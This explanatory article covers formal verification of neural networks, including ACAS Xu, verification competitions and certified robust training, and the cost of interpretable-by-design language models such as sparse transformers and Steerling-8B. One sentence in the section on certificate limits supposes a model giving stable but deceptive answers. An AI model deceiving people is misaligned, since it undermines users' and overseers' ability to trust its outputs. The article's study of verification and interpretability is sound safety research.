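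The main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The table shows some of the properties the team checked.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
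|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart vertically, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
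| If they are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the network repeats it or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample found | 11 hours |

The slowest successful proof took 50 hours for a single network. The counterexample exposed a real inconsistency that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, the team could not fully rule out that rounding errors had affected a result.

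These run times are now out of date. The 2026 competition included all ten original properties, which made 186 checks across the 45 networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools completed all 186, including the five on which Reluplex had timed out, and the winning tool often took about two seconds per check.

### Did the verifier determine their size?

The ACAS Xu networks suit a verifier very well, but their designers describe making them small to save memory and speed up lookups, not to ease verification. The system originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and there was concern that certified aircraft hardware would not have enough memory for it. In 2016, the year before Reluplex, Julian and colleagues proposed replacing the table with a neural network. The developers later replaced that single network with 45 smaller ones to make lookups faster, and all 45 together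 need less than three megabytes.

*Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) attributes the division of ACAS Xu into many small networks to hardware constraints and to "considerations that did not include verification". Julian and Kochenderfer, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on the networks. Their account is retrospective but credible, because the paper argues for designing networks to be verifiable, and ACAS Xu would have been an excellent example if verification had motivated its design. The verifier benefited from the division but did not shape these networks, since the engineers would have divided them anyway to save memory and time.

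Kuper and colleagues advised designers to deliberately make networks easier to verify by keeping them smaller, even if this reduced accuracy, and by using piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU. In their early experiments, the solver usually performed better on networks with many narrow layers than on those with a few wide ones.

### How hard is verification in general?

Better software cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but a method that could quickly find one in any network that has one would also give a fast way to solve a large class of notoriously hard problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

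The proof builds a network out of one of those hard problems, known as 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, one has a list of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three things to be true. The task is to find values that meet all the conditions. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU neuron can test a condition on q<sub>1</sub>, q<sub>2</sub> and q<sub>3</sub> by calculating

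1 − max(0, 1 − q<sub>1</sub> − q<sub>2</sub> − q<sub>3</sub>).

For each condition in the 3-SAT problem, the network computes 0 if all three literals are false and 1 otherwise. It then adds up the results for all n conditions. The total can reach n if and only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Some extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. The competition includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved all of them in 2026.

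Some architectures avoid the exponential growth. In a network with two inputs and one layer of 100 ReLU neurons, for example, each neuron switches between on and off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, and the network is linear within each one. A verifier can easily check 5,051 regions, but it couldn't feasibly check 2<sup>100</sup> combinations of on and off neurons. For any fixed number of inputs, the number of regions grows polynomially with the number of neurons, but the degree of the polynomial is the number of inputs, so this doesn't help with a photograph that has thousands of pixels.

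Two-level lattice networks are easier to verify because of how they combine linear functions. Such a network takes the lowest value in each group of functions and outputs the highest of these values. To prove that the output never exceeds a limit, a verifier can check, for each group, whether all its functions could exceed the limit for the same input. This requires one linear program per group, and the largest lattice networks in the competition have 64 groups. A lattice network can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but it may need far more pieces.

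The monotone networks used for credit scores are even simpler to verify. If raising any input never lowers the score, then within a range of applicants, the one with the lowest value of every input gets the lowest score, and the one with the highest value of every input gets the highest. Running the network on those two applicants therefore gives the exact range of scores, however many neurons the network has. As with lattice networks, the designer restricts the network's form to make proof easier.

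### What verifiers could handle by 2026

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, had seven entrants in 2025 and thirteen in 2026. α,β-CROWN won both years and supports sigmoid, tanh and trigonometric functions as well as ReLU. PyRAT supports softmax. Other entrants are more limited, and one newcomer, Bright, accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU.

Verifiers may also be getting easier to write. Two developers using an AI coding assistant wrote Vibecheck, which came a close second in 2026, in about two months. If others can repeat this, adding support for a new architecture may no longer take years of specialist work, though the mathematics will remain hard.

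The table shows how many checks the two best tools completed on six of the 2026 benchmarks, according to Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Checks | Best tool | Second-best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 200 | 123 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | 158 |
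| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 200 | 178 | 177 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 16 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in both years. Its architecture dates from 2014 and it has been a competition benchmark since 2022, so the maximum size has not grown recently. Some of its 18 properties are also easier to check than its size suggests, because they allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons with a single possible case. The CIFAR-100 networks are far smaller, but 40 checks on them went unsolved, partly because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, had removed the easy ones. Even on small image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5 per cent of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

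The best transformer result needs confirmation. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, far more than any rival. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal faulty verifiers. A tool that answered "proved" every time would probably get a perfect score. ACT also solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 checks and gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so the next-best transformer score, 123, is a safer guide.

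These transformers are also very small, with two or three layers, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet16 and about two million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. Leading companies usually no longer publish the size of their models, but the gap is unlikely to have narrowed.

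Language models are hard to verify because of the number of possible inputs as well as the size of the models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of ten tokens. A verifier that could only run the model and observe its outputs might have to try them all. To avoid this, it would need either a way to reason about the model's internals or a much narrower set of texts, such as those that fit a fixed pattern.

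Researchers have proved properties of parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) establishes bounds on the attention scores in individual early layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, for small changes to a handful of sample inputs. The bounds don't guarantee what the model will write. The competition's sentence classifier has a similar limitation. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the 4,000-parameter network that takes those numbers as input.

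Some tools handle larger networks by giving up the guarantee of an answer. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, which means that any proof they produce is valid, but they may fail to prove something true. Developers can often accept this because an inconclusive result is safer than a false assurance.

### How benchmarks favour some designs

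The competition's networks are not a random sample of those in use. The 2026 overview lists ReLU as a component of 21 of 25 benchmarks, sigmoid of four, softmax of one and GELU of none. This partly reflects ReLU's popularity in older image classifiers, but some benchmark designers also changed their networks to suit the tools.

The formally verified vision transformers are the clearest example of networks designed to suit the verification tools. Their designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads because larger transformers would have been too hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation, the usual way of keeping a transformer's internal numbers in a manageable range, with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation is non-linear because it divides by a quantity calculated from the current input, whereas batch normalisation is linear after training because its constants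 are then fixed.

Benchmark designers made other changes to suit verifiers. An object-detection benchmark replaced the main part of the well-known YOLOv2 with a much smaller network "for simplicity of verification". In a benchmark on flying a small drone, the α,β-CROWN team replaced the equations of motion with a ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that ReLU was the only non-linear function the verifier had to handle. Another benchmark concerns database indexes, which normally use a tree of small networks in which the first network's output determines which one runs next. Many verifiers could not handle that selection step, so the designers trained one larger network instead.

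The designers recorded their reasons, which is good evidence that the verifiers' limits caused these changes. But as with the rebuilt DAVE-2, nobody had to use the simplified networks commercially.

File formats also impose limits, and in two cases these made the networks more complicated. Until 2026 the competition used the first version of VNN-LIB, a language for writing down properties. It could not express a property that compared a network's output with its input, so the network in an aircraft-taxiing benchmark was given an extra connection that carried the input through to the output. VNN-LIB also lacked trigonometric functions, so a team that needed them to check predictions about a power grid built the calculations into its network.

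Converting a network to a common format can also make it harder to verify. A lattice network has several separate paths, but many tools accept only fully connected layers, so the benchmark's designer combined the paths into large layers whose weights are mostly zero. The resulting networks have up to 67 million parameters, which greatly overstates their complexity, and a general-purpose verifier may be unable to use the structure that made the original networks easy to check.

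The rules add a further bias, because competing teams vote on the benchmarks and have an incentive to choose networks that their tools can handle. Benchmarks with support from at least half the teams go into the regular track, and the rest go into a secondary one. Even so, the selection has broadened, and the vision transformers and VGGNet16 moved from the secondary track in 2025 to the regular one in 2026.

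The 2026 competition also introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, a format that can express non-linear properties and comparisons between several networks. Designers can now state some properties directly instead of altering a network to fit the format. Tool developers widely adopted the new version, and their tools could handle most of the benchmarks written in it. However, four of the new benchmarks exist only in that version. One of them uses a network that combines several kinds of input, and only two of the thirteen tools solved any of its checks.

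## What does training a network to be verifiable cost?

Researchers have redesigned networks to suit verifiers and measured the loss in accuracy. On simple images such as handwritten digits, the loss is often less than one percentage point. On small colour photographs it can reach ten or twenty points, depending on how large a change to the image the proof must cover. Some methods make an ordinary network easier for an existing verifier to check. Others, known as certified training, build the proof into the training.

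### Fewer weights and fewer undecided neurons

*Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) argued for "co-design", training a network to be both robust and easy to verify. The main network, which had two convolutional layers followed by 100 fully connected neurons, classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The verifier had to prove that changing each pixel by up to a tenth of its range could not alter the answer. Every version of the network used adversarial training, in which the algorithm looks for small input changes that fool the network and trains it on them.

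The team first made the weights sparse, with many set to zero, so that the verifier's linear programs would contain fewer variables. They penalised large weights during training and deleted any weight smaller than 0.001. They also removed the on-off switch from neurons that were nearly always on or nearly always off.

Their last change was a training penalty meant to turn undecided neurons into stable ones, which are always on or always off. For each neuron, the team calculated a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the weighted sum and added the penalty −tanh(1 + lu). The penalty is close to −1 when l and u have the same sign, which makes the neuron stable, but it can rise towards 1 when their signs differ. Training therefore adjusts the weights to move the whole range to one side of zero.

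| Training method (each row adds to the one above) | Test accuracy | Images proved robust | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 seconds |
| Deleting tiny weights | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 seconds |
| Removing switches that rarely matter | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalty on unstable neurons | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.5 seconds |

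The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of an hour each. The others cover 10,000 images, with a limit of two minutes each. The team turned a network that was nearly impossible to verify into one that the verifier could usually settle in under a second, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

The same method hurt performance far more on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. When each colour value could change by up to 8 of its 255 steps (written 8/255), the stability penalty raised the share of images proved robust from 7 to 20 per cent, mainly because the verifier finished in time on more images. But test accuracy fell from 51 to 40 per cent, and the share of images the network classified correctly under a strong attack fell from 31 to 27 per cent. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these photographs may need more unstable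 neurons.

Requiring verifiability can also favour a smaller network over a larger one that withstands slightly more attacks. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 of the pixel range, the larger version withstood 93 per cent of attacks and the small one 92 per cent. But the verifier proved the larger version robust on only 60 per cent of images, compared with 81 per cent for the small one.

### Changing the neurons or the finished network

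A parametric ReLU neuron outputs z when z is positive and az when z is negative, where training sets the slope a. In the earlier example of the verifier's triangle, a slope of 0.5 halves the error at z = 0, from 1.2 to 0.6. A slope of 1 removes the error, but the neuron is then linear and contributes nothing that a linear formula could not. *Verification-friendly Networks* (Leofante, Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2023) reports a tenfold reduction in verification effort and 30 to 100 per cent fewer timeouts, with no loss of accuracy.

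In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) start from a trained network. They use linear programming, one layer at a time, to find the smallest weights that leave the network's answers unchanged on a set of validation examples. A zero weight passes no approximation error to the next layer, so the verifier's ranges stay narrower.

They tested this on digit classifiers of up to eight layers with 200 neurons each. For the largest network and pixel changes of up to 0.02, one verifier proved 69 per cent of the test images robust, up from 5.5 per cent, and its average time fell from 325 to 140 seconds. Accuracy stayed in the same range. The paper's most striking figure, a 76-fold increase in verified images, comes from a network on which the number rose from one to 76 out of 200.

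The smaller weights also made at least one network actually more robust. An exact verifier examined 1,800 possible misclassifications by a small network and ruled out 41 before the change and 1,237 after it. In 269 of these cases, it had found a real fault in the original network.

Baninajjar and colleagues also tested networks on medical data. Accuracy rose on average from 91.5 to 92.0 per cent for networks that detect irregular heartbeats. For networks that detect epileptic seizures, it fell from 85.7 to 82.5 per cent, though the verifiers could prove up to 24 times as many samples robust. A hospital might reasonably prefer the original seizure detector, since a missed seizure can be fatal and the proofs cover only tiny changes in the signal.

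### Networks built for logic solvers

In a binarised network, each weight and each neuron's output is either −1 or 1. Such networks need little memory, so engineers use them on phones and other small devices. The networks also happen to translate exactly into Boolean logic, so a SAT solver, a program that solves logic problems, can check them.

The translation can be very large, because every neuron depends on every value in the previous layer. Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *In Search for a SAT-friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*, therefore also allowed weights of zero. On MNIST, this cut a network from 623,000 non-zero parameters to 32,000, while accuracy fell from 96.5 to 96.4 per cent. Accuracy rose on two harder datasets. The solver had failed on the original networks, usually because it ran out of memory. With the change, it solved at least 95 per cent of the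 problems within 100 seconds each in nearly every setting.

The team also adapted the stability penalty from Xiao and colleagues, which made solving three to six times faster and lowered accuracy on MNIST by another half a point. But it sometimes made the network more vulnerable. For one pair of digit classifiers, with changes of up to 5 brightness levels per pixel, the solver found successful attacks on 13 of 100 images for the network trained without the penalty and on 43 for the one trained with it.

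These comparisons also leave out any accuracy lost by using a binarised network. The binarised network's accuracy of 96.5 per cent is well below the 99 per cent that Xiao's ordinary network reached on the same digits, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

### Interval bounds

Many verifiers begin by calculating ranges with interval arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues give an example with one input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. The first computes x + 2, so its output lies between 2 and 3. The second computes 2 − x, so its output lies between 1 and 2. The network's output is their sum. Interval arithmetic adds the two lowest values and the two highest values, which gives a range of 3 to 5, but x cancels out and the output is always 4.

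The range is too wide because interval arithmetic, as *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, does not track how the neurons depend on one another. The first neuron is lowest at x = 0 and the second at x = 1, so they cannot both be at their lowest at once. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) gives the general rule. The centre of each range is multiplied by the weights W, but its width is multiplied by their absolute values |W|, so negative weights never cancel any uncertainty.

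If the second neuron also computed x + 2, interval arithmetic would give the exact range, 4 to 6. In *T4V*, Lin, Ivanov and colleagues use this by penalising negative weights during training, so that most weights in a layer have the same sign. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found large gains in verifiability with small losses in accuracy and robustness, but beyond a certain point both fell sharply. If all the weights in each layer had the same sign, the network would be monotone, like the credit-scoring networks described earlier. None of its neurons could subtract a dark pixel's value from a bright neighbour's to measure contrast, which may be why accuracy eventually falls so sharply.

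### Training on the worst case

In certified training, interval bound propagation (IBP) uses interval arithmetic to carry the ranges through the whole network and calculate the worst result they allow for each training image. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to improve that result.

Suppose the output of the two-neuron network must stay below 4.5. It already does, but IBP gives a maximum of 5, so the algorithm keeps changing the weights. It could bring the IBP maximum below the limit by setting both input weights to zero. Each neuron would then output 2, and both the true output and the calculated range would be 4. The network would compute the same function as before, in a form that a crude method can verify. But if the opposing weights also did something useful, removing them would reduce accuracy.

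Training a network for one method of proof may not make it easier to verify with another. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which each of two certification methods worked much less well on networks trained for the other.

The best results now come from combining IBP with adversarial training. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a "student" with the same architecture to do well on the IBP bounds and to match the teacher's outputs when someone attacks the image. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to match the teacher's internal values instead.

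The table compares their results on CIFAR-10 with older ones. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the answer.

| Method | Standard / certified at 2/255 | Standard / certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2018 (history) | 61.1% / 45.9% | 40.5% / 20.3% |
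| IBP alone, with later tuning (history) | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% |
| SortNet, 2022 (not a ReLU network) | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / 40.4% |
| De Palma, February 2026 | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% |
| Melis and colleagues, June 2026 | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% |

At 2/255, the best certified accuracy is about 14 points below the same network's standard accuracy. At 8/255, the gap for that method is 18 points, and the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has barely improved on that of well-tuned IBP.

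The teacher is a better baseline for measuring how much accuracy is lost by training for provability, because it has the same architecture as the student and differs only in its training. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues' teacher classified 88.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly, 9.5 points more than the student. It also withstood a standard set of attacks on 72.4 per cent of images, against 68.4 for the student. But the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten images it tried, even with 1,000 seconds for each. At 8/255, the student's accuracy on unaltered images was nearly 20 points lower than the teacher's.

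### Limiting sensitivity by construction

A network can also be designed so that its structure guarantees a limit on how much its output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than L times that distance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, and a small change to the input cannot grow as it passes through.

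Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this becomes a certificate. If distance means ordinary straight-line distance, the prediction cannot change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

With L = 1 and scores of 3 and 2, the radius is about 0.71. Running the network once gives both scores, so there is no need to search for counterexamples.

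Ordinary networks of fully connected or convolutional layers also have a Lipschitz constant, which is easiest to bound by multiplying the constants of the layers. If each of 20 layers can double a change in its input, the bound is about a million, and the certified radius is uselessly small. Designers therefore restrict the weights so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Some penalise such increases during training, which only approximately enforces the limit. Others calculate the weights with a formula that always satisfies the limit, or update them in a way that never breaks it. Training must also reward a wide margin between the top two scores, since otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

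Requiring a network to be verifiable can determine its whole architecture. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) wanted layers that preserve distances exactly. They proved that a convolution applied separately to each channel of an image can do this only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing the sign of its values, without blending neighbouring pixels. Their network therefore has no convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position, mixes the channels with distance-preserving matrices, and uses absolute value in place of ReLU.

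On CIFAR-10 this design reached 85.0 per cent standard accuracy and 73.2 per cent certified accuracy for changes of total length up to 36/255. These figures are higher than those in the table but not directly comparable, because the table's figures limit the change to each colour value rather than the total length. Changing all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 produces a total length of about 111/255, three times the radius that Hu and colleagues certified. However, their certificate also covers a change of 36/255 to a single value, which exceeds the per-value limit of 2/255.

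Because the certificate needs only one run, these networks can be much larger than those that search-based verifiers can handle. Hu and colleagues trained one with two billion parameters on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. It reached 57.0 per cent standard accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at the same radius. Ordinary classifiers a fraction of that size exceed 80 per cent standard accuracy.

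Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so the effect of a small change can grow without limit as the input grows. Researchers have designed substitutes with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For now, a developer who wants this kind of certificate would have to give up the architecture behind today's language models.

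### Why does the gap exist?

Standard accuracy exceeds certified accuracy mostly because the network can be fooled, and loose bounds in the final check explain little of the difference. For the 2/255 student of Melis and colleagues, attacks succeeded on images that account for about 11 of the 14 points of difference. At most 3 points come from images on which the network was robust but the verifier could not prove it. At 8/255, that figure is under 1 point.

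Loose bounds during training may matter more, since they push the network towards weights that suit imprecise calculations. But tighter bounds have usually produced worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard for the training algorithm to optimise them. De Palma points to newer research suggesting that networks trained with tighter bounds could represent more functions if someone solved that problem.

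There is good evidence that early certified training restricted networks more than necessary. Compared with IBP alone, the 2026 method raised standard accuracy at 2/255 by 12 points and certified accuracy by 9, so the earlier networks had not reached the best available trade-off. When Melis and colleagues reduced the weight given to IBP on another dataset, standard accuracy, resistance to attack and certified accuracy all improved at first. Certified accuracy collapsed only after further reductions.

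Part of the loss of accuracy also seems to come from robustness itself. The teachers were not trained to be provable, but their standard accuracy still fell from 88.7 per cent when trained for changes of 2/255 to 73.6 per cent for 8/255. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should still be possible in principle, because people give the same answer before and after such a change, but it may be hard to learn one from a limited number of examples. When Hu and colleagues added artificially generated images to the training data, a CIFAR-10 network of the same size gained 3 points of standard accuracy and 6 points of certified accuracy.

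The type of network also affects certified accuracy. SortNet, whose neurons limit sensitivity by design, beats the best ReLU network by more than 4 points at a perturbation size of 8/255, but trails by 8 points at 2/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have "fundamental limitations" at the larger size. If so, the most suitable architecture will depend on how strong a guarantee the developer wants, even with better training.

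### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and that prediction is certified, the network is guaranteed to make the same mistake on every nearby image the certificate covers. Researchers can exclude such errors from certified accuracy only because they know the correct labels for their test images, and the images a car captures on the road have no such labels.

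The proof also covers only very small changes. Moving a camera slightly can shift the edge of a sign by a pixel and alter the values along that edge by far more than 8/255. A shadow, a sticker or a dirty lens can change pixel values by as much. A designer could define a set of changes that includes some of these, but would need a new proof and possibly a new training method.

Text has no obvious equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Adding the word "not" is a small edit that should change the answer, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact. A model could also give perfectly stable answers that were all deceptive.

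## Can language models be built to be easier to interpret, and at what cost?

Researchers have built language models that are easier to interpret than an ordinary transformer, but most are small. The drawbacks range from a few per cent more prediction error to needing a hundred times the computing power or more. These researchers changed the architecture specifically to make it easier to assess, unlike the designers of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

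### Why ordinary transformers are hard to read

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated features of the text. For example, it might respond to both French words and dates. One proposed explanation is superposition, where a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to represent three features. It could represent them by the neuron values (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. If only the first feature is present, the check gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the negative results into 0. Two neurons can therefore carry three features without error, as long as only one appears at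 a time. If the first two appear together, the checks for those two each give 0.5 instead of 1.

This arrangement works because most features are absent from most text, so they rarely interfere with each other. But the first neuron's activation changes whenever any of the three features appears, so a person looking only at that neuron cannot tell which feature caused the change.

The residual stream also makes transformers hard to interpret. It is a list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds its output to. If one of the numbers is 5, one layer may have added 3 and another 2, but the total does not show how much each layer added. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, argue that this makes it impractical to work out what each component does. Switching off a component may not reveal what it does either, because other components can take over its work.

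Some tools, such as natural language autoencoders, try to read ordinary models despite these problems, but the projects described here change the model itself.

### SoLU and the features it may have hidden

In 2022, Anthropic tried to make language models easier to interpret by changing the activation function. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues replaced the usual function with SoLU, which multiplies each value entering a layer's neurons by the weight that softmax gives it (x × softmax(x), where x is the list of values).

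SoLU favours neurons that are much more active than their neighbours. If four neurons receive 5, 1, 1 and 1, the first outputs 4.74 and the others about 0.02. If all four receive 2, each outputs 0.5. A feature spread evenly over many neurons therefore becomes weak, which pushes training towards using one neuron per feature.

In a blinded comparison, people could quickly find a plausible explanation for about 60 per cent of neurons in models using the SoLU activation function, up from about 35 per cent without it. But SoLU also made the models worse at predicting text, and the team had to add an extra layer normalisation after it to recover the lost performance.

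The extra normalisation step may have undone part of the benefit, because it can preserve a feature spread over several neurons. Suppose the four neurons receive 2.1, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.9. SoLU shrinks these to about 0.58, 0.43, 0.58 and 0.43. Normalisation then subtracts the average and rescales the result to 1, −1, 1 and −1, a pattern as strong overall as the one produced by a single very active neuron.

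Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features easier to see while hiding others. Their score counted the neurons that people could explain, so it would not have detected information left in patterns across neurons.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few places in the residual stream. This makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

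Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each update, the algorithm keeps only the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up non-zero.

The team made other changes to make the model easier to interpret. At many points in the network, they kept only the largest quarter of the activations. They replaced layer normalisation with a version that does not subtract the average, so zeros stay zero. They also made the attention heads, which carry information between tokens, unusually small. Small heads seemed more likely to serve a single function, but they run less efficiently on hardware.

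The team trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could still do the task almost as well as required. They removed a neuron by fixing its activity at its average over the training data. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, which shows that the model was using it.

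One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit works as follows:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

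The circuit has only nine connections. Its main components have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a researcher could plausibly have found the circuit by following them, without knowing the task in advance.

### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a model that would normally cost $10 million to train would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

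These sparse models are much less efficient than dense ones, partly because today's chips are designed to multiply full matrices, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little time. The training method also calculates an update for every weight, including those it will set back to zero. The team expects better software and training methods to help, but thinks sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to become as efficient as dense ones.

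Setting more of a fixed-size model's weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, because training could place those weights in more positions. But going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability proved hard. Training on more text reduced the model's prediction error but generally made its circuits larger, so some of the models that are easiest to interpret may be undertrained.

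The team therefore does not propose sparse weights for frontier models. They would like to build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and look for patterns that also occur in dense models.

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable. In a model with 999 zeros for every non-zero weight, the zeros alone make almost every weight interpretable, so the result for non-zero weights is more informative. Explaining each weight still does not explain how millions of them work together.

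### Steerling-8B's named concepts

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is much larger, with eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model forces most of the information behind each prediction through a set of concepts, many of which have names.

The last layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, h, for each position in the text. The model then uses h to calculate a score for every token it might write there. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

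h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of 33,732 named concepts, u is the contribution of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. The scoring step is linear, so each token's score splits exactly into the same parts. If the model writes "goal", a user can see how much of that word's score came from a concept such as football. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute at a time.

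To get the named concepts, Guide Labs used AI to label more than a trillion tokens of training text. It trained the model to recognise the labelled concepts in each passage, keep the named and unnamed parts independent, and leave little in ε.

Interpretability also influenced the more basic choice to make Steerling-8B a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, whereas most language models write one token after another. To measure how much an input word matters, a user must compare the model's output with and without that word. A diffusion model is better suited to this comparison because, unlike an ordinary model, it is trained on text with masked words. Madsen and colleagues give this as one advantage of the diffusion design.

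The exact split applies only to the last step. It shows how the concepts affected the score, but not how the transformer determined which concepts were present. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

The leftover part ε also matters. The concepts, including the unnamed ones, account for about 88 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a score. The team tried removing ε from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, its score levelled off at about 31 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the version that kept ε. Guessing among the four options would give 25 per cent, so removing ε eliminated nearly half of the smaller model's advantage over guessing. The team kept ε.

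### Does Steerling-8B show that interpretability is free?

Steerling-8B averages 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Madsen and colleagues say this is within about 10 per cent of comparable open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute, and conclude that the design "does not come at the cost of capability". The table shows their averages for the basic models and for versions trained to follow instructions, which were tested on a different set of six benchmarks.

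| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

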